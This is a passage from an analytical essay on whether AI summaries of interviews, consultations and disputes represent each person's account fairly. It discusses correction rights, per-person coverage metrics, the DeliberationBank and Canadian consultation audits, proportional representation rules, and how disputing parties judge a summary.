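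The same court set a limit on correction in *Nowak* (2017), in which a failed exam candidate asked to see their script. The court held that the script and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that candidates can't use the right of correction to improve their answers, because the script accurately shows what they wrote. The script would be inaccurate if it contained another candidate's answers, and the comments would be inaccurate if they didn't record what the examiner really thought. The law handles misattributions, such as mixed-up answers, well. Opinions and paraphrases are harder, as three possible sentences in Chloe's medical note show.

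| Sentence in the note | What Chloe said or did | What the right of correction offers |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient skidded on a wet floor." | She said Amara skidded into her | A clear correction |
| "Patient blames a colleague." | She said Amara skidded into her | An argument about whether describing is blaming |
| "Patient seems anxious about returning to work." | She asked when she could go back | Probably only the right to add her own statement |

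The UK's data protection regulator advises that a record of an opinion is hard to call inaccurate if it clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. This makes sense for a doctor's impression, which other doctors may need even if the patient disputes it. It makes much less sense when the model produced the word "anxious" and the doctor signed the note without thinking about it. By the reasoning in *Nowak*, the sentence is arguably inaccurate because no professional had made that assessment when the model wrote it. An organization can avoid the problem by telling the model to leave out judgements about a person's mood or credibility and letting the professional add them.

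Omissions are also hard to fit into the law. "The claimant left after a family dispute" may be true of someone who also described threats from the police. The right to complete incomplete data seems to apply here, but every summary is incomplete on purpose, so the two sides would have to argue about which facts matter. The threats obviously matter in an asylum claim, but many other cases are less clear, and adding the person's own sentence is quicker than settling the argument.

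### Should staff do the checking alone?

Speed is the most obvious of the serious reasons to leave the checking to staff. If the pilot's saving of 23 minutes per case held for all of the roughly 17,500 cases the Home Office handles in a month, it would free about 6,700 working hours. Sending out summaries, translating them and answering objections would use up some of that time. Claimants also want their decisions soon.

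Safety and confidentiality weigh more in social work. A note may name the neighbour who reported a parent, or record what a woman said about a violent partner who reads her letters. A patient may see a suspected diagnosis before anyone has explained it. A claimant who mentioned two different dates has a reason to ask for one to be removed.

These arguments are weakest for asylum interviews. The claimant already receives the transcript and can get the audio, so a summary of the same interview reveals no secret. The Home Office could send the summary with the transcript. Many claimants would need help to read it in English, but they already need that help with the transcript, which is much longer. A correction would not have to erase the original sentence. The claimant's objection could appear beside it, with a reference to the recording, so that the caseworker can see both dates and ask about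 them.

Staff checks also depend on how carefully busy people read. Ministers say that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reading transcripts, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because a reader who knows the outline of a case can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. Caseworkers in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But the summaries gave no references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers aren't required to check the summary against the transcript.

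The time saved may not shorten anyone's wait, either. Open Rights Group calculates that initial decisions per month have fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staffing or policy may explain this, so the figures don't show that the program slowed decisions. But they make it harder to argue that allowing a few days for corrections would slow an otherwise fast system.

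In social work, the reasons for secrecy usually concern particular passages. A council can withhold a neighbour's name and still show a mother the sentences that report what she said. If showing her those sentences could put someone in danger, a second professional can compare the note with the recording instead. For most visits, the social worker could read the main points aloud before leaving and ask what is wrong or missing. This takes a few minutes and catches a false warning before it reaches the file.

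## Measuring whose accounts are left out

A social worker can read the main points back to one family, but a government that has received thousands of comments can't do that with everyone who wrote in, so it needs another way to find out whose views are missing from a summary. Checking for false sentences won't reveal the omissions. If a summary of the warehouse meeting read, "Amara said the floor was wet. Ben said signs were out," both sentences would be true, but an insurer would still conclude that nobody had disputed the signs.

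### Why rare views disappear

The number of people who mention a problem is a poor guide to how serious it is. Suppose 1,000 employees send in comments on safety and a model has six sentences to summarize them. If 300 people complain about wet floors, the floors will get a sentence. If three people report that a fire door sticks, a sentence about the door would take up as much room but cover a hundredth as many people. The model will probably leave the door out or write something like "Some employees raised maintenance issues", which is true but too vague to get the door fixed.

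Summaries can omit disagreement even when there is room for it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that models lose it while combining opinions, although they have all the information. For about 40% of the films in their collection of reviews, critics openly contradicted one another about some aspect, such as plot or pacing. GPT-5 handled these conflicts reasonably well, but some smaller models did much worse.

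Their remedy is to decide what the summary should say before a model writes it. One model lists what each critic thought of each aspect, a formula finds the overall verdict that differs least from the critics' verdicts, and a second model puts that verdict into words. A formula like this can still leave out a lone dissenter's account. If three people say signs were out and one denies it, "signs were out" has the lower total disagreement because it contradicts one person instead of three. A formula that minimizes the largest disagreement with any one person produces a tie, so the summary can report a dispute.

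Which views an AI summary keeps also depends on the model. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops that accept food assistance benefits must stock. All four were 93% to 96% accurate at telling whether a comment supported the rule. But GPT-5.4 found 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium only 137, and the models' labels rarely matched. Some of the mismatch comes from different names for the same theme, but an agency that checked only how well the models identified support and opposition would not notice the mismatch.

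When the models were given a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them, because a comment that made several arguments still had to go under one heading. When a human annotator revised a label after seeing the models' suggestions, the annotator often chose one that no model had proposed.

Models may also prefer certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the public's. Personal experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8% of claims. *DOCKET* warns that a summarizer with the same habit would tell an agency what "the median lawyer would have said". That is a plausible guess, but writing a comment is a different task from summarizing other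 people's.

### Coverage person by person

The simplest way to find missing accounts is to calculate coverage separately for each person. Count the points a person made, and then count how many reach the summary without being credited to someone else:

$$c_i = \frac{\text{points of person } i \text{ that survive}}{\text{points that person } i \text{ made}}$$

For the faulty three-sentence summary of the warehouse meeting, the count looks like this:

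| Person | Points made | What happened to them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | The wet floor made her skid into Chloe | The cause appears, credited to the whole team | 1/1 |
| Ben | Signs were out | Appears as a fact, without a name | 1/1 |
| Chloe | There was no sign; she reported the leak on Monday | The first is missing and the second went to Ben | 0/2 |
| Dev | He has no record of a report | Missing | 0/1 |

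The average is 0.5 and the minimum is 0. This count is lenient because it credits Amara and Ben for points that appear without their names. If a point counted only if it appeared under the speaker's own name, all four people would score 0.

Averaging over people gives a different result from pooling all the points. Here the pooled score is 2/5, or 0.4. If Amara had made 20 points and all of them had survived, the pooled score would rise to 21/24, or 0.88, even though no more of Chloe's or Dev's points would have survived. The average per person would stay at 0.5.

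An average can still hide people who were left out, because 0.5 could mean that everyone kept half of their points or that some people kept none. With four people, the lowest score shows whether anyone was left out entirely. With 5,000 people, the lowest score will nearly always be 0, so researchers compare the averages of different groups or count how many people fall below some cut-off. They also need software to count the points, since nobody can list the points in 5,000 comments by hand for every new summary.

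### DeliberationBank

The largest test of this kind is DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers wrote ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?" For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

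Five models then wrote 750 summaries, each covering between ten and several hundred of these opinions. The researchers recruited 4,500 other people to rate them, six for each summary. Each rater first wrote an opinion on the question, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Raters also compared it with a second summary.

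These raters were proxies, because their own opinions were not among those summarized. A rater who held a view that none of the 300 had expressed would correctly find it missing, but leaving it out would not be an error in the summary.

The researchers used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person would rate a summary, given the question, the person's opinion and the summary. They then had 18 models summarize between 10 and 300 of the original opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in its source. The benchmark scores therefore predict the ratings of people whose opinions were summarized, although DeliberationJudge was trained on ratings from people whose opinions were not.

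Averaged over the four qualities, the scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. These scores look worse than they are because the researchers converted each mark $r$ to $(r+1)/8$ to fit the comparisons onto the same scale as the marks, so a mark of 5 becomes only 0.75. The scores of 0.55 and 0.62 correspond to marks of about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5.

Summaries improved as models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference. Most models did better on questions with two sides, probably because two positions are easier to summarize than dozens of unrelated ones.

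### Feeling outnumbered and being unusual

To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions each on tariffs and the effects of AI. They asked each person whether most Americans would see the matter differently, and counted everyone who answered yes as a minority.

They also used a definition that doesn't depend on how people see themselves. Software turned each opinion into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Within each side of the tariff debate, and within each theme of the AI answers, they then measured how far each opinion was from its 20 nearest neighbours, compared with how far those neighbours were from others. The 10% that stood out most counted as the minority.

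Both minorities had lower representativeness scores than everyone else. For people who felt outnumbered, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI. For people with unusual opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size as the unusual ones differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the gaps. Across all ten questions, the average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models.

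The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Fewer than 10% of those in at least one of the two minorities were in both. The researchers also report a 1.8% overlap on tariffs. If that is a share of all respondents, it is about 18 people, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

One person felt outnumbered but, like many others, was unsure about the tariffs and wanted more data, so searching for unusual texts would miss them. Another thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, a reason hardly anyone else gave. This person didn't feel outnumbered, so asking people whether they feel that way would miss them.

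Researchers also define minorities by social group, such as gender or party, or by which side has fewer supporters. An organization that says its summaries protect minority views should explain which kind of minority it means. At the warehouse, only Chloe denies that there was a sign, and only Ben says that signs were out. If a colleague supported Chloe, her wording and her own sense of her position could stay the same, but she would no longer be outnumbered.

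### How far to trust DeliberationJudge

Nobody in either minority rated the summaries. The gaps are DeliberationJudge's predictions, so they are only as accurate as the judge. The table shows how closely several judges' scores correlated with people's ratings.

| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Fit for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
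| GPT-5, shown five examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DeliberationJudge on two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The LLM judges did worse without examples. The researchers report an overall correlation of about 0.48 for DeliberationJudge and about 0.20 for the next best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge also takes only 0.03 seconds per opinion, compared with more than 8 seconds for most LLM judges, which makes it practical to score a summary against 1,000 opinions.

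But a correlation of 0.47 is too weak to tell whether a summary represents one particular person. It may be enough to compare groups, because errors in both directions cancel out over hundreds of people. The judge may also be unreliable on other subjects. It learned from ratings on the same ten questions, and its predictions were much worse on school phone bans and flexible working (last row).

Averaging doesn't cancel an error that always goes in the same direction. DeliberationJudge's training data included few unusual opinions, so it may give such texts low scores whatever the summary contains. The random groups can't rule this out, because their opinions are mostly ordinary. Hesitant wording could cause the same problem for people who feel outnumbered. Comparing the judge's errors for minority and majority raters would show whether this happens, and it should be done before anyone follows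 the researchers' suggestion to use DeliberationJudge as a reward model. Better still, the 1,000 people could rate the summaries themselves.

### Canada's consultation on AI

Canada's government asked the public 26 questions for its national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Several language models sorted the responses, officials reviewed the results at various stages, and the output fed into a public report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) checks two six-sentence summaries from the report, one on education and skills and one on safety and public trust. After removing very short, duplicate, off-topic and French responses, Mahajan had 2,496 people's answers on education and 2,757 on trust.

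Mahajan's coverage score uses embeddings instead of counting points:

$$c(i) = \max_{j} \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of everything person $i$ wrote on the topic, and $s_j$ is the embedding of summary sentence $j$. Their cosine similarity is 1 for texts with identical meaning and near 0 for unrelated texts. Each person's score is the similarity between their writing and the closest of the six summary sentences.

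To judge the scores, Mahajan replaced the six sentences with the responses of six randomly chosen people, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random quotes had an average coverage of 0.565 on education and 0.579 on trust. The official summaries had 0.514 and 0.533, which Mahajan reports as 9.1% and 8.0% worse than chance.

Next, Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) below the average. This applied to 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust. Software had also grouped the responses by meaning, and the excluded people were concentrated in a few groups. These are the critical ones, along with one that mostly wanted regulation:

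| Topic | Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
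| Trust | Scepticism towards AI's trustworthiness | 415 | At most 2.4% |

The last figure follows from the others. The exclusion rates that Mahajan gives for five of the seven trust groups account for 412 of the 422 excluded people, which leaves at most ten for this group.

Mahajan concludes that the summaries made people appear to agree by leaving out dissent. If that is right, the government has a serious problem that checking for false sentences would not reveal.

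### Testing the audit

The overall exclusion rates are weak evidence because the cut-off moves with the scores. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded. Mahajan also tried other cut-offs, and the results were close to what the bell curve alone predicts.

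| Cut-off below the average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The figures for individual groups are more informative, because 88.1% of one group fell below the cut-off and nobody in another did, a difference the cut-off can't explain. The groups also ranked in the same order at every cut-off, and the same groups were at a disadvantage with two other embedding models. So the summaries were worded very differently from what those people wrote.

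It is less clear whether they were left out because they were critics. Two groups of sceptics, totalling 719 people, were almost fully covered, but half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation was left out. The trust summary also ends by reporting strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. The group names are not a firm guide, because GPT-4o-mini chose them after reading the ten most typical responses in each group. The name "Distrust in technology and oversight" is itself an AI summary of 193 people, none of whom checked it.

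The comparison with random quotes also has problems. A "quote" was everything a person had written in answer to up to three questions, so six quotes could contain far more than six sentences. Quotes also share the style of the other responses, unlike an official report. Mahajan's methods section lists a comparison with a restyled version of the summary, but the results section doesn't give that version's score.

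The difference may also be less certain than Mahajan reports. Both official summaries scored only about two standard deviations below the average random draw. If the draws follow a bell curve, about one in fifty would score that low by chance, whereas Mahajan reports fewer than one in a thousand.

A more basic difficulty is that similar wording doesn't mean agreement. "There was no sign" and "Signs were in place" share a topic and similar wording, so an embedding would probably place them close together. Chloe would then count as covered by the sentence that contradicts her. The Canadian summaries may contain an example. One sentence says that critical thinking was emphasized over narrow technical training, but the people whose responses were closest to it wanted the humanities to replace training in AI. A model that compared the sentence with those responses classed it as reversing their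 position.

A fair summary can also get too low a coverage score. Mahajan points out that "concerns about job displacement" is a reasonable summary of a warning that AI will destroy the teaching profession, but the two phrases are not very similar. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that someone was left out.

The audit also found that the education summary contained only 13.2% of the respondents' key phrases, while 76.7% of the summary's own key phrases came from the responses. Mahajan calls this asymmetry inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the software found 2,272 phrases in the responses and 30 in the summary. Any honest six-sentence summary would leave out most of the respondents' phrases and take nearly all of its own from the responses.

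More worryingly, 154 of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics fell below both cut-offs. If exclusion from one summary had nothing to do with exclusion from the other, about 54 would have. Some probably held the same unpopular opinion on both topics, but writing style seems to matter too, because short responses had lower scores on both. A response as short as "Keep AI out of schools" gives an embedding little to match and perhaps a summarizer little to quote.

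Nobody asked the respondents whether the summaries were fair. A follow-up could start with the 366 places in the two most excluded groups, and a few dozen replies could show whether those people felt ignored or recognized themselves in the sentence about scepticism. Mahajan's software includes pages where people can check whether a summary represents what they submitted, so a government could add this step to its next consultation.

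### How much space each view deserves

Even a perfect measure of coverage can't determine how much a view should get. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that summarizing means selecting and combining, which makes it a kind of collective decision. Like an election, it needs a rule for how much weight each view gets.

*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two rules for dividing a summary's space among groups. Equal representation gives every group the same space, and proportional representation gives each group the share it had in the source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, applied the proportional rule to product reviews grouped by star rating. They counted a summary as unfair if any group's share of the summary was less than 80% of that group's share of the source. GPT-4's summaries failed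 this test for 74% of the Amazon products. The test is strict for a short text that may have to represent five groups, and summaries written by people also failed often.

Strict proportions also reward repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a product whose reviews are two-thirds positive and keep making the same two points, while the negative third raises four different ones. A proportional summary would have to repeat the praise and drop some of the complaints. They propose comparing how well the summary covers the average review in each group:

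$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| p - p_k \right|$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $p_k$ is the average coverage in group $k$, and $p$ is the average over all reviews. One sentence can cover many similar reviews, so the summary doesn't have to repeat a point they share. Suppose equal numbers of drivers and packers comment on warehouse safety, and the summary covers 0.6 of what the drivers wrote and 0.2 of what the packers wrote. The overall average is 0.4 and the score is 0.2. A score of 0 would mean that both groups were covered equally.

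One unequal summary may be due to chance, so Li and colleagues add a second measure, which averages each group's advantage or disadvantage over many summaries and only then drops the sign. This measure is 0 if half of a company's summaries favour drivers and half favour packers by the same amount, but it stays at 0.2 if they all favour drivers. Almost all of the 13 models they tested consistently favoured some groups over others. Those models are now old, but a company could run the same test on a year of its own accident summaries.

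Both measures require someone to define the groups in advance. A standard from voting theory, *justified representation*, lets the groups emerge from what people want. If $n$ people share $k$ places, then any group of at least $n/k$ people who want the same thing should get at least one. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, applied this standard to public deliberations, where only a few of the questions that citizens propose reach a panel of experts. A list of questions $W$ fails if there is a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people and an unasked question $q$ such that

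$$\min_{i \in S} u_i(q) > \max_{i \in S} v_i(W)$$

Here $u_i(q)$ is how well question $q$ matches what person $i$ wanted to know, and $v_i(W)$ is how well the best question on the list matches it. Everyone in the group would get more from $q$ than anyone in the group gets from the list. The audit finds the largest group for which this is true and divides its size by $n/k$. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means that the list left out a group large enough to deserve a place.

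In six of 12 past sessions, the moderators' lists scored above 1. The worst score was 2.23, in a session with 293 people and 11 questions, where about 60 people could have agreed on one question that nobody asked. GPT-4o's lists scored better on average than the moderators' in ten sessions, but their average was still above 1 in three. A program that chose the best combination of the citizens' own questions never scored above 1. De and colleagues note that people may also trust their own questions more than a model's, and quoting people in a summary has a similar advantage.

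These lists are not summaries, and De and colleagues estimated what people wanted from the similarity between questions, so their audit shares a weakness with the Canadian one. But their standard is useful for judging the Canadian summary. With 2,757 people and six sentences, a group needs about 460 members to deserve a sentence on trust. The 193 people who distrusted technology and oversight fall well short of that. Adding the people who rejected AI or doubted its trustworthiness brings the total to 929, enough for two sentences, but the summary has only one on scepticism. The missing sentence is a reasonable complaint, but a much milder one than an exclusion rate of 88.1% suggests.

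Justified representation is only a minimum requirement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) warns that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy it, in which case the other five on a list of seven could be any opinions. A balanced version requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) offers a way to see who has too much influence. Each chosen statement counts as one unit of influence, which its supporters share. If eight people support one statement and two support another, each of the eight has 1/8 of a unit and each of the two has 1/2, four times as much.

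The most direct test is again to ask people. Lazar and Manuali describe an experiment on abortion policy in which GPT-4 wrote a short list of statements under the balanced rule and the researchers assigned one to each person. 84% of the people asked said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is better evidence of representation than any similarity score, but it doesn't show what the other 16% would have wanted the list to say.

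Proportional rules suit a consultation, where the number of people who hold a view is part of what the government wants to know. They suit an accident much less well, because a single witness can be right about a sign when everyone else is wrong. With four people and three sentences, $n/k$ is about 1.3, so nobody at the warehouse could claim a sentence without an ally, and Chloe had none. When a summary describes a dispute, it may be safer to require that each side accept it, however many people are on that side.

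## Judging a summary when the parties disagree

Requiring each side to accept a summary works only if people will accept a fair account of their own dispute. Chloe might object to "Ben said signs were out; Chloe said there was none" because it makes Ben sound as credible as her, and Ben might object because it makes Chloe sound as credible as him. If each of them would reject any account that includes the other's side, their ratings depend more on the quarrel than on the quality of the summary.

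### One broadcast, two complaints of bias

The best-known evidence for this worry dates from 1985. In 1982, Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut after Israeli troops moved into the west of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight of the students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed.

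| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each group of partisans thought the news favoured the other side, partly because they had different ideas of what a fair report would contain. The pro-Israeli students put 22% of the responsibility on Israel and the pro-Arab students 57%, so a report somewhere in between would have looked wrong to both. The groups also disagreed about what they had just watched, giving different estimates of the number of favourable and unfavourable references. They still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for this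 difference, so both kinds of disagreement seem to have contributed. With a written summary, people can settle an argument about content by counting sentences, but it is much harder to settle what a fair summary would contain.

The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was fair, because Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness and left that question to others. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, although the better-informed neutrals were about midway between the two camps. Partisans who said they knew more about the conflict also saw more bias against their side, possibly because they noticed what was missing. An angry participant's complaint may therefore be correct.

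The effect also depends on people caring about the subject. The same researchers showed supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan articles about the 1980 election after it was over, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of the supporters felt strongly about either candidate.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average difference between the two sides of 0.67 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve and you pick one person from each side at random, there is about a 68% chance that each will find the report less favourable to their own side than the other person does, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is a strong tendency, but many people don't show it.

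People's judgment of a summary can also depend on who they think wrote it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes two experiments in which 1,197 Americans read an article about gun regulation. They were told that it was written by a journalist, an AI, or both together. People saw less hostile bias when they believed an AI had written the article, except those who already had a positive attitude towards AI. Ben and Chloe might complain less about the same minutes if they were labelled as AI-written, so a comparison between human and AI summaries should hide who wrote them.

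### Both sides can approve of the same text

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether opponents can approve of the same text. They collected AI answers to real, often loaded questions about 20 political issues, such as abortion and gun control. 7,434 Americans stated their positions on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

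On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Answers did this most reliably when they gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. These balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side, surprisingly close to the score of about 0.75 for answers that argued only for the rater's own side.

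This is good evidence against the claim that opponents reject every even-handed text. The approval is fairly lukewarm, though, since "agree" counts as 0.75 and "neither" as 0.5. On abortion, the balanced answer reduced the conservative side's approval by 26%. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Ben and Chloe would probably be harder to please, since nobody in the study stood to lose a compensation claim and the answers didn't report anything the raters had said.

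*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about having a language model play the two parties instead. In its experiments, using models to make partisan news less biased made readers on the other side more receptive, but the models' estimates of the effect were too high.

### Asking each party about its own position

A better way to reduce hostility may be to ask each person a narrower question, "Is your own position stated as you would state it?", instead of "Is this summary fair?" Chloe can say yes without conceding anything to Ben, because the question is about what she meant, which she can mostly settle, and not about what happened.

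Mediators do something similar when they restate a person's case until the person accepts the restatement. The psychologist Carl Rogers, quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, proposed a strict version for arguments, in which people may speak for themselves only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "to that speaker's satisfaction". Teaching material from Syracuse University's Maxwell School calls this kind of listening a "checking out" process because the speaker can confirm or correct what the listener heard. According to Scientific American's *Why Hostility Can Bring People Closer Together*, mediation manuals also advise making each person confident that they have been understood, although the article is about how hostile mediators can be surprisingly effective.

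At the warehouse, a mediator might tell Dev, "You're saying that nobody reported the leak." Dev would answer, "No, I'm saying there's no entry in the log." The mediator would try again with "You found no entry in the log", and Dev would accept that. After doing the same with the other three, the mediator would have four statements, each accepted by the person whose view it describes, although the four people still disagree.

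Software can follow the same procedure. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people wrote down their view on a political issue, saw an AI summary of it, and answered the question "Does this capture your view well enough?" Anyone who answered no could edit or rewrite the text. But "well enough" encourages people to let small errors pass, and answering yes is less work than correcting the summary.

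People may not be able to separate the narrow question from their general feelings. Stray and colleagues asked participants about approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarized the issue and whether it included their own view, and the responses all correlated strongly. Someone who dislikes an answer may therefore claim that it ignored their view when it didn't. But the question's wording does matter somewhat. When people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, agreement that it was fair fell by at most 2%, less than approval did. Chloe can also compare the sentence about her with her own words in the transcript, which the study's participants couldn't do. A direct test would be to keep the sentence about Chloe the same, make Ben's case sound stronger or weaker, and check whether her answer changes.

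Even honest answers to the narrow question miss some problems. The sentence "Chloe said there was no sign, although signs were out" states Chloe's position correctly, and Ben has no reason to object, but "although" implies that Chloe was wrong. Someone also has to check the wording that connects the positions. Parties can also use restating to strengthen their case. If Ben wants his sentence to read "Signs were clearly visible at both ends of the aisle", the summary should mark this as his addition after the meeting.

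### Four ways to combine two ratings

A developer choosing between two summaries needs a rule for combining the parties' ratings. Suppose Ben rates summary A at 8 out of 10 and Chloe rates it at 3, while both rate summary B at 5.

| Rule | A (8 and 3) | B (5 and 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| Highest product | 24 | 25 | B |
| Highest minimum | 3 | 5 | B |
| Smallest difference | 5 | 0 | B |

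The mean depends on total satisfaction, so Ben's three extra points for A outweigh Chloe's two extra points for B. The product depends on proportional gains, so raising a 3 to a 4 increases it by a third, whereas raising an 8 to a 9 increases it by only an eighth. The minimum depends only on the less satisfied person's rating. The difference favors equal ratings, even if both are low.

People who know how these rules work can manipulate any of them. In each row below, the person who dislikes the outcome changes it by giving false ratings.

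| Rule | Who lies | False ratings | New scores | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Chloe | A: 1 instead of 3 | A 4.5, B 5 | B |
| Product | Ben | B: 4 instead of 5 | A 24, B 20 | A |
| Minimum | Ben | B: 2 instead of 5 | A 3, B 2 | A |
| Difference | Ben | A: 4 instead of 8; B: 1 instead of 5 | A 1, B 4 | A |

If a summary's score is the lowest mark any party gives it, anyone willing to mark it low enough can come close to vetoing it. Asking for a reason with every low mark makes this harder, because someone can check a complaint like "It says I agreed, and I didn't" against the recording but can't check a 2 given without explanation.

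Stray and colleagues fix the worst fault of the difference rule by adding a step. They first discard any text if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The texts that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, $P$. From these they choose the text with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

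Without the first step, the smallest-difference rule would pick a summary rated 5 and 5 over one rated 9 and 6, although both people prefer the second. If a text on the frontier scores equally with both sides, the smallest-difference and highest-minimum rules both pick it. With only a few texts to choose from, the two rules may pick different ones. For example, a summary rated 9 and 6 has a higher minimum than one rated 5 and 7, but also a larger difference. In the political study, the choice of rule mattered little because the balanced answer usually came close to equal approval. It won on 60% of the issues.

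The product of the two ratings depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a summary rated 9 and 2 beats one rated 4 and 4, by 18 to 16. If the scale runs from 0 to 9 and every rating drops by one, the same opinions give 8 and 9, and the second summary wins. Choosing by the mean, the minimum or the difference would give the same result on either scale.

Multiplying shares of agreement avoids this, because a share has a natural zero. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used this method to choose principles for a chatbot from 275 statements by members of the public. Its measure, group-aware consensus, essentially takes the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement and multiplies those shares together. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. With two groups, a statement could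 reach that score if 85% of each group agreed, or if everyone in one group and 72% of the other did. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.48.

### How people argued

A summary can state each position correctly and still leave out what happened between the people. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) describes an online argument about capitalism in which one person sincerely answered a question and the other rudely dismissed the answer. The first person responded with sarcasm, then apologized and explained the point again, and the second thanked them. An ordinary summary by GPT-3.5 reported only their opinions about capitalism. When the researchers asked the model to describe how the conversation had developed, it wrote that things became heated but remained "argumentative, but civil". It still left out the apology, which a mediator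 might consider the most important moment.

People also find such summaries hard to write. Annotators working alone kept leaving out things that seemed obvious to them, so the researchers paired them. One person read the transcript, and another, who hadn't seen it, asked questions about it and wrote the summary. Fifty summaries took about 140 hours.

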